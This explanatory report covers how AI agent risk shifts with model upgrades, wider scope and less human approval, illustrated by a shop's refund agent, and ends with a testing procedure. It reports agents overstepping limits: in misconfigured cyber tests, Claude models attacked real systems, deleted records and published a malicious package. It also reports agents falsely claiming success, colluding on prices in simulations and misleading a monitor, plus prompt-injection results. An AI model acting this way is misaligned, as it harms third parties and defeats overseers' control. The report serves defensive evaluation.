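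Astra may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model voiced this suspicion, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. That is some reassurance, but the comparison excludes only suspicions that the models wrote down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

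### Newer models that did worse

In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 as the successor to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially, but resistance to prompt injection got worse. In a Gray Swan test with 19 scenarios and 100 attempts each, the chance of a successful attack rose from 6.0% to 9.6% with extended thinking, and from 4.8% to 14.4% without it.

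Anthropic warns that its recent models have nearly saturated this benchmark, so the measurements are noisy. But it also ran a one-week competition in which expert attackers tried to hijack several models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 was again easier to hijack than Opus 4.7, though harder than comparable models from other developers. So Opus 4.8 was probably an improvement for a programming team worried about deleted files, but it may not have been for a shop whose agent reads strangers' letters.

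OpenAI's models have moved in both directions as well. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card. The failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. The commentary also argues that a test on which any model scores 99.8% is too easy to be realistic, so the true difference is hard to judge.

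The change in risk also depends on which model is being replaced. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5, its direct predecessor. It also accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify more readily than Opus 5 does, which would be a particular concern for the refund agent because any customer can write that a manager has already approved the refund. But it is less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint or falsely claim that it has finished a task.

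NeuronFeed reports that in business simulations run by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. An operator using such a model to set prices would want more runs before choosing between them.

Newer models may still overstep less in general. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions in live systems fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Most of the releases above also improved on most measures. An operator can reasonably expect a new version to be better on average, but cannot assume it will be better on the particular risk its own agent faces.

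### The same instructions, read differently

A new model version can increase risk by following instructions more faithfully. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer's agent whose resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% after a move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so attacks succeeded nearly five times as often. The newer model followed instructions more closely and literally, including those an attacker had placed in documents the agent retrieved.

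Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications and so has an interest in the conclusion. The figure comes from a single agent on the company's own test system, and Zang doesn't give the number of attacks, so it isn't a reliable general estimate for GPT-4.1. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.8 are better evidence that an upgrade can reduce resistance to injection, although they concern a different model and don't test Zang's explanation.

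Independent evidence on the effect of a new model with unchanged instructions comes from another field. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade, from 0 to 3, how relevant a text passage was to a search query. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model version and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

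UMBRELA, one of the two sets of instructions tested, asks the model directly for a grade, while EXAM has it check the passage against a list of questions first. On the 2019 test collection, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM. Because the effect of the upgrade depended on the instructions, a provider can't determine it for its customers, who alone have their instructions.

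Yu and colleagues also examined why newer versions of Google's Gemini Flash went wrong where older ones had been right. Under UMBRELA, the most common cause was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, which accounted for 31.3% of cases. Another 13.9% came from applying the criteria too strictly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions under study, sorted the cases by cause, though the researchers checked 50 by hand. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a new model gave too much weight to the word "unworn" in the policy and refused a refund for a jacket that a customer had tried on once.

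Some changes make a model more cautious. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on questions about people from different social groups, using passages that stated the answer. Accuracy fell from 81.3% for Opus 4.7 to 72.1%, and about 97% of the wrong answers were "cannot be determined". In the refund agent, a similar shift would send more easy cases to staff. This would do little direct harm, but staff with a longer queue may check each draft less carefully.

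Instructions also have gaps that an old model never exposed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra may have recognized that the environment was simulated, and AISI was still studying how far that affected the results. The shop's instructions probably cover the mistakes the old model made during testing but omit things it never tried, such as offering store credit or asking a customer for bank details.

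### Safeguards that fit the old model better

The checks that operators and providers put around a model often depend on how that model behaves. Anthropic's probes for prompt injection, for example, are detectors trained on a model's internal representations, which can differ between versions. In a coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker with up to 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, and with extended thinking on, the attacker succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 60.0% against Opus 4.7. With safeguards, it succeeded in 37.5% against Opus 4.8 and 25.0% against Opus 4.7.

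The two models were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but the safeguards protected the older one better. The difference with safeguards is only five scenarios out of 40 and could partly be chance. The single-attempt figures with safeguards show the same pattern, at 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.43% for Opus 4.7. A gap therefore remained on this test, although Anthropic concludes that its safeguards close the gap in practice.

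The effect of the confirmation policy in OpenAI's simulated workplaces also varied by model. It cut misaligned outcomes by more than half for Sol and by about an eighth for Astra, which had fewer left to prevent. Sometimes a safeguard stops being useful. Claude Code used to add a reminder to the files it read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after finding that it no longer gave a measurable security benefit with any model in the product. Anthropic had test results to support that decision, which a team would lack if it removed a check merely because the new model seemed more careful.

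A new model version can also bring different default settings. Zang notes that the default content filter thresholds in Google's Gemini models vary by version. If a developer hasn't set a threshold, some newer models block nothing, while others block content rated medium risk or higher. Changing only the model name could therefore turn off a filter.

### Regressions behind a better average

A regression is something the old version did correctly or safely and the new one does not. An average score can hide regressions when improvements elsewhere outweigh them. Yu and colleagues measured regressions directly by taking each judgement an older model got right and checking whether the newer one did too.

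Meta's Llama 3 gave the human grade about 23% of the time under UMBRELA, and Llama 3.1 about 38%. On the average alone, this is a large improvement. But Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 6.7%. They describe regression rates as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but the accuracy figures add up only if the rates are shares of all judgements. On that reading, out of every 100 judgements:

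- Llama 3 got about 23 right.
- Llama 3.1 got about 7 of those 23 wrong.
- It got right about 22 that Llama 3 had got wrong, so its total was 23 − 7 + 22 = 38.

In an upgrade that looked like a clear success, the new model failed on more than a quarter of what the old model had done correctly. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of all judgements regressed, which was nearly half of those the older model had got right. Smaller version changes generally caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the regression rate under UMBRELA was 2.3%.

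Reverting to an older model can also cause regressions. An operator that returned from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would regain the 7 lost judgements but lose the 22 new ones, which is the 21.8% regression rate that Yu and colleagues report for reverting. They raise this because providers often cut the price of older models, which tempts customers to downgrade. It also matters for rollback, because restoring the old model brings back its known behaviour, including mistakes that users may have stopped watching for.

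These percentages come from search grading and would be a poor guide to how often a refund agent regresses. The test counted any grade that didn't exactly match the human one as an error, even a near miss, and the Llama models were small. Random variation probably doesn't explain the results, because three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical averages.

The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Its old model agreed with experienced staff on 480 of 500 past requests. If the new one agrees on 485, it might have fixed 5 of the old mistakes and made no new ones, or it might have fixed 17 and made 12 new ones. In the second case, staff who have learned which drafts to distrust would be checking the wrong ones. The 12 new mistakes might also all be refunds to people who never bought anything, while the 17 it fixed were slightly ungenerous replies. A reviewer can see this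 only by comparing the two models case by case and weighing the mistakes by the harm they do.

A drop in total safety flags can also hide an increase in one category. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, the share with a less serious flag fell from 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. GPT-6 Sol, a later and cheaper model, also received fewer flags overall than its predecessor, but more for data exfiltration. For an agent that handles customer records, data exfiltration flags may matter more than the total.

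### Changes the operator did not choose

The provider can also change the shop's model if the shop requests it through an alias. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, so an alias that always pointed to the newest Flash model would have switched the shop's agent three times in about three and a half months. Zang advises operators to pin both the model and its safety settings, and to rerun injection and tool-abuse tests at every upgrade.

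*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The second drop was largely due to formatting, because the June version wrapped its code in extra marks that a computer can't execute. The code itself had not necessarily become worse, but any software that ran the model's output directly would have failed.

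A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the scores it published at launch. A name that refers to one dated version is safer, but it works only as long as the provider keeps that version running. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Requests to a retired model would fail, so the operator has to switch by the provider's deadline, whether or not it has finished testing. Retirement also prevents the operator from rolling back to a known-good configuration that used the retired model.

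A different model may answer a request sent to a current one. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 in certain high-risk areas, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened in 23% of runs on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, including about half of the coding runs but fewer than 10% of the computer-use and tool-use runs. Attacks succeeded at similarly low rates, in 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 4 of the 5,471 that did not. A refund agent would probably trigger this fallback much less often than a benchmark full of simulated attacks.

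A model switch can also be hard to notice. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers running long agent tasks found that Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response. An operator who saves only the responses could blame the wrong model for a bad decision.

Faults in the provider's systems can change a model's output even when its weights stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem on three overlapping bugs that had degraded Claude's answers since August. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. This bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.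 The third came from a compiler fault that interfered with how the system chose the next word.

No customer had changed anything, and pinning the model version would not have helped. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A customer that replayed the same past requests every day would have had a better chance of noticing, if enough of those requests reached the faulty servers.

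## How does a wider scope change the risk when the model and tools stay the same?

The shop's third proposal is to run its refund agent all day without staff checking its work. The agent would keep its model, record lookup and $50 refund limit, and its only new permission would be to send the replies that staff now send. It would judge each letter as it did before, but it would handle more letters, perhaps of different kinds, and nobody could stop a bad reply before it went out.

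### More tasks and more copies

Suppose the agent does something harmful in 0.1% of its tasks, such as sending one customer another customer's address. At 200 tasks a day, it causes harm once every five days on average. At 20,000 tasks a day, it causes harm 20 times a day, although it is no less reliable.

The shop's first review could easily have missed such a fault, because the chance that 500 test requests contain no case of a 0.1% fault is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Even if reviewers saw no harmful outcome in 500 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That would mean about one harmful outcome a day at the lower volume and 120 a day at the higher one. A clean result on 500 requests might therefore be enough for a small shop but far too weak for a large one.

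Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to narrow this gap. They estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities, which grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. For the shop, 500 test requests would allow forecasts for up to 500,000 requests, or 25 days of work at 20,000 a day. The forecasts presumably hold only while new requests resemble the tested ones.

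A limit on each action also protects less as volume grows. If the agent issues at most one refund per request, the shop could lose up to $10,000 a day under the $50 limit with 200 daily requests, and up to $1 million with 20,000. Only a limit on the daily total would keep the maximum loss where it was.

To handle 20,000 requests, the shop would probably run many copies of the agent at once. Copies with the same model and instructions tend to share the same weaknesses, so a false story that fools one will probably fool the others. Copies can also interfere with each other. If two letters about one order reach two copies at the same time, each may find no earlier refund and pay $40, so the order is refunded twice.

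### New tasks, users and data

An agent may serve one group of customers badly even if its average in the first review was high. Suppose 25 of the 500 test requests came from trade customers, and the agent agreed with staff on 15 of those and on 465 of the other 475. The total is 480 agreements, or 96%, which the shop approved. If the shop then opens the agent to more trade customers and they come to send half the requests, agreement falls to about 79% at the same rates. A group of 25 is too small to give a reliable rate, but 15 out of 25 would be reason enough to test more trade requests before widening the scope.

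A new task can also put an old tool to a use that nobody reviewed. If the shop asks the agent to compensate customers for late deliveries, the agent can use the refund tool unchanged. But the policy document covers faulty goods, so the agent would have to decide for itself how much to refund for a three-day delay. OpenAI's Presence, a product for customer-service agents, starts each deployment with one specific job. The agent gets only the knowledge and system access that job requires, and the company decides when the agent needs approval and when a person should take over. A company that adds a second job to such an agent has to revisit all of those choices.

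### OpenAI's tests of dots

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by text message, email and Slack. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and often hands part of a job to other agents. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, so the tests published at their launch show what can happen when a known model gets a much wider scope. Scope wasn't the only change, because dots also have a new harness, with a time budget that guides how long they work. For some tests, OpenAI ran the same model in Codex, its coding agent, for comparison.

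Dots did worse when they had to keep many tasks apart. In one test, a dot received an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. The limits on what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, so the dot had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and its confirmation policy. OpenAI flagged moderate scope violations in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and in 19.7% with ten. It found no severe breach or data theft.

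That increase is larger than the extra tasks alone would explain. The episodes grew from seven tasks to twelve, and if every task carried the same independent chance of a violation, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The model may keep track of limits less reliably as tasks accumulate, but the difference could also be due to chance because the number of samples was small. The twelve-task result improved when OpenAI set an explicit reasoning budget, so the rate also depends on the settings.

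OpenAI calls these violations moderate because a reasonable user may not strongly object to them. Its examples are editing a shared document and carrying information between unrelated tasks. A refund agent that carried information between tasks might quote one customer's order in a reply to another, which the shop would have to report as a privacy breach. Operators therefore have to grade the severity of each violation for their own agent.

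Another test changed the dot's scope or permissions mid-task. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. In the four episodes they got wrong, the limits were somewhat ambiguous. Passing all 17 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in six, but the pattern suggests that operators should state scope changes explicitly rather than expect the agent to infer them.

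On several other tests, wider scope brought no measurable harm.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persisting after a warning forbids an action | Simulated time budgets of 4 minutes, 30 minutes, 4 hours and one year | 17.2%, 15.4%, 15.4% and 15.0% of runs |
| Malicious emails in bulk | 100 runs of 500 emails, 166 of them attacks | No successful attack |
| One malicious email, refined after each failure | 2,638 attempts | No successful attack |
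| Misleading hints about what to do next | 151 tasks | No misaligned behaviour |
| Simulated workplaces, harder cases only | The same model in dots and in Codex | 0.84% severe misalignment with dots, slightly lower than with Codex |

The time budgets were simulated, with a clock the model could check and a tool for waiting. OpenAI adds that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks at the one-year setting, so its lower rate there may reflect less engagement. The results suggest that a longer deadline alone doesn't make Astra more likely to ignore the warning, though it still did so in about one run in six.

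The email results are strong for an agent that reads mail from strangers, particularly because the automated attacker knew the dots' confirmation policy. But human attackers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested. The remaining attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques across several channels. A shop that tells its agent to deal with everything overnight and never wait for an answer is giving it permissive instructions.

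OpenAI got these results after adapting its safeguards. It wrote a custom confirmation policy for dots, and the dots harness gave that policy higher priority than Codex does. It also added dots-specific instructions to auto-review, in which a second model judges certain risky commands and can block them. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action. The company judged these safeguards sufficient for launch, but its results don't show how dots would have behaved with the old ones. An operator that extends an agent's hours without changing its confirmation policy can't assume the agent will do as well.

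### Long sessions and forgotten rules

Running time is a poor measure of how much an agent can do wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent: one renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. If the refund agent starts a new session for each letter, running 24 hours a day means more short jobs, and the extra risk comes mainly from volume and the lack of supervision. If it keeps one session open all day, it can also lose track of its instructions.

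A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears this limit, most harnesses use context compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the session continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, but 36.8% of those on what not to do or touch. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover what it was building from its files, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

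In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models were given rules such as a $100 spending limit, worked for a while, and were then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of cases overall, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. For the spending limit, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, and the rate was 38% when it didn't.

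Chen used very short summaries, so these figures are a poor estimate for ordinary products. Raising the summary budget from 15 words to 300 cut the violation rate from 28% to 7%. Compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses preserve, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when a user gave the same rules in conversation.

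If a manager tells the refund agent in the morning not to refund clearance items that day, the agent may lose the instruction by evening. It would probably last if the manager put it in the standing instructions, or if the harness repeated it after every summary. Repeating instructions this way brought violations back to zero in Chen's tests. The $50 limit is the safest because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

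Tests built for short tasks can miss problems like these. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 adversarial scenarios with a four-turn limit and again with a ten-turn limit. The clearest change was in failures that build up over many steps, where the unsafe rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks behaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. When a restriction blocked it, the model often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. That model was new, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of running time, but it shows that passing short tests is weak evidence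 about long runs.

An agent that works for months may also keep notes about customers or past decisions. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) distinguishes such memory from learning that changes the model's weights. An operator can delete a harmful document or note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Today's deployed models generally don't learn from their users by changing their weights. But a refund agent whose notes include "manager approved an exception for loose seams" could start granting that exception to everyone, without any change to its model, tools or instructions.

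### Less approval

People who approve an agent's actions can catch its mistakes, but their questions can also change what it does. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three jobs that were impossible to finish without breaking a documented rule. One was to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. The correct response was to stop and report the problem. When the researchers told agents to finish the job, and repeated the push up to six times whenever an agent tried to stop early, violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models.

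With that pressure in place, the researchers also tried different kinds of simulated user. For the three models whose weights are public, the combined violation rates were:

- 68.8% with no user present
- 65.3% with a user who said "I trust you" and told the agent to keep going
- 41.7% with a user who asked the agent to justify its last action before continuing

The first two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so a person who approves everything may provide little more protection than having no one there. The users were scripts and every task was impossible by design, so the figures don't predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work. But the refund agent could face a similar situation if the shop told it to clear the queue by morning and one letter couldn't be resolved within the policy.

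Lee and colleagues also tried an easier substitute for a questioning user, telling agents working alone to log their actions and the basis for each decision. The violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, but one model broke the rules just as often as before, even though it wrote the log every time.

Manual approval also tends to decline without anyone deciding that it should. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which it considers a workable form of oversight, but this requires someone to be there. Anthropic also classed only 0.8% of the actions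 on its public platform as irreversible, but the example it gave was sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent would do all night.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a person can't review every action in advance if the agent runs unattended for long periods. It describes one alternative, designed for healthcare, in which agents at several levels check the work and pass harder cases upwards. The lower levels absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, which is useful but well below the three-quarters that the shop's staff caught in the earlier example.

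### Surroundings that differ from the approved ones

An approval also assumes that the agent's environment is what its operators believe it to be. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which that assumption failed. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

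The models handled the contradiction differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target and recognized that it was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed the package. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model eventually realized that its target was real and stopped, though it continued in most reruns from earlier points. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its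 task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined conflicting evidence about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

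A model's false belief about its surroundings can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

These conditions were extreme, because the models were told to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the isolation the testers intended would have prevented the incidents. In a later simulation that tried to provoke the same conduct, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but an operator still can't count on a model to notice that its instructions describe the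 wrong situation and to act cautiously.

### The refund agent at night

The shop could create a milder version of this mismatch if it starts sending replies automatically but doesn't update the instructions, which tell the agent to write drafts for staff to check. The agent will still write as if staff will read each reply first. It might include a customer's full record for the staff member's convenience, or make a generous guess and add a note asking someone to confirm it. Both are reasonable in a draft but harmful in a reply that goes straight to the customer.

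Even with correct instructions, more mistakes would reach customers. At 200 requests a day, with the same error and catch rates as in the earlier example, the number would rise from two a day to eight. The shop would also lose its record of those mistakes, because it learned of them through staff corrections. If the agent's error rate later rose from 4% to 6%, the shop might first find out from complaints.

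Refunds need separate attention because the agent already issues them without human approval. During the day, someone reading the drafts might notice several customers telling the same story about a loose seam. At night, a dishonest customer with 40 accounts could repeat that story until morning and collect up to $2,000.

The agent could still work all night but leave its drafts and any refunds for staff to check and send in the morning. Customers would get their answers early the next day, and the shop would take on little of the risk of having nobody there.

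## How can a change be tested before release?

The shop can remove some risks by design, as it would by holding the night's drafts until morning, but it has to measure the others. The same procedure works for all three of its proposals:

1. Record the full configuration of the old version and the new one.
2. Run both versions on the same cases.
3. Compare the results separately for each kind of harm.
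4. Attack the new version with attempts it has not met before.
5. Release it to a small share of customers.
6. Watch the results, and restore the old version if they pass a limit agreed in advance.

### Recording the configuration

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by four components: its prompt, tools, model (including the version and sampling settings) and the logic that controls the order of its steps. AWS recommends also keeping a version history of tool permissions, decision boundaries and the thresholds at which the agent hands a case to a person. Each version should include a description of the change, its author and its test results. If a provider doesn't expose an exact model version, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests at least logging the model's name and the time of each run.

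The record should include the agent's memory. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with stored experience then failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier calls even when the tool's definition showed the change, and then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. If the shop tests a changed refund tool on an agent with an empty memory, it could approve a change that breaks the live agent, which has months of notes.

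A new model also has to read notes that the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade? (2026)* tests this by having two models each write notes on 48 histories and then read both sets of notes. The shop can run a simpler check by copying the live agent's notes into the test version.

### Running both versions on the same cases

The shop runs both versions on the 500 past requests from its first review, with the same order records, policy text and notes. A stand-in for the payment system records each refund without paying it. The old version has to run again because its score of 480 may predate small changes to the instructions or tools.

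Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a simple measure of how far two versions differ:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g(x) is the kind of outcome a version chooses for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request. The shop can estimate D as the share of test requests on which the two versions differ.

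In the earlier example, the new model could have reached 485 agreements with staff by fixing 5 of the old mistakes and making no new ones, or by fixing 17 and making 12. If every disagreement is about whether to refund, refuse or ask a person, D is at least 1% (5/500) in the first case and at least 5.8% (29/500) in the second.

The measure doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, so someone has to read the 29 requests. It also misses changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same, such as a $50 refund in place of a $20 one or a reply that now includes another customer's address. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend scoring correctness as well. The measure also doesn't cover how the agent reached its decision, so an agent that opened 40 customer records before refusing a refund would count as unchanged.

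An agent can also handle the same request differently from one run to the next, so the shop should first compare two runs of the old version. If they differ on 4% of requests, most of the 5.8% difference may be noise.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. The fixed set makes results comparable over time. The fresh set might include letters about products the shop didn't sell last year.

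Researchers call a regression on a single case a negative flip. The new version got 12 of the old version's 480 correct decisions wrong, a negative flip rate of 2.5%. Only the 29 requests on which the versions differ can show which one is better, and the new version was right on 17 of them and the old version on 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 46% of the time. The shop therefore has no real evidence that the new model is better overall, but it can examine the 12 new mistakes.

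Predicting which requests will regress would save a lot of work, but Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found no signal that was best across six model updates and six benchmarks of exam questions, mathematics and programming. They tested the model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the update had shifted its output or internal state. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of shifted output helped more often on harder mathematics and code.

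Confidence also worked much less well in realistic conditions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it ranked a regression above a non-regression 82–85% of the time among questions the old model had answered correctly. An operator handling live requests doesn't know which questions those are. Across all the questions, the figure fell to 59–63%, where 50% is guessing.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some regressions but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the highlighted cases showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the signals require access to a model's internal workings. Providers of hosted models don't give that access, so for now the shop has to find regressions by running the cases.

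### How many runs a comparison needs

Because an agent's behaviour varies, Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. An inconclusive result means the test needs more runs.

An agent can pass every test run and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the dots' 17 passes out of 17 on explicit permission changes rule out only rates above about 16%.

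Comparing two failure rates takes many more runs. For a test with 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on small scenarios for $227, about 3 cents each, but estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. The table uses 3 cents and $5 per run.

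| Failure rate, old → new | Runs per version | Cost for both versions at 3 cents a run | Cost at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 200 | $12 | $2,000 |
| 5% → 10% | 430 | $26 | $4,300 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | $138 | $23,000 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 23,500 | $1,410 | $235,000 |

A refund agent that reads one letter and a few records probably costs relatively little to test, so the shop could afford to look for a doubling from 1% to 2%. The same test would be hard to afford for an agent that writes software for hours at a time.

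Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at those higher prices. The 100 runs are enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points, for example from 90% to 80%, if the team already knows the old version's pass rate. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 210 runs of each.

A team can reduce the cost of testing by using a sequential test, in which it checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough either way. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78%. The team can also compare records of how the agent worked, such as which tools it used and how long it reasoned. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail scores detected none. A change in how the agent works isn't necessarily harmful, though, so this method is better for finding cases to inspect than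 for approving a release.

Repeating one case also doesn't replace testing different ones. If the shop runs 30 letters ten times each, the 300 runs show how consistent the agent is on those letters but give little evidence of how it would handle other kinds of letters.

### Contracts and gates

The shop also has to decide which results would stop the release. Chishti and colleagues propose that operators write production contracts, which are measurable rules for what the model must and must not do. Operators would group tests by risk and hold any update for review if one or more groups missed their thresholds.

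One example is an assistant that writes code. Code that works with databases must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must follow the required format every time, and security tests must find no violations. An excellent score on the database tests can't make up for a security violation.

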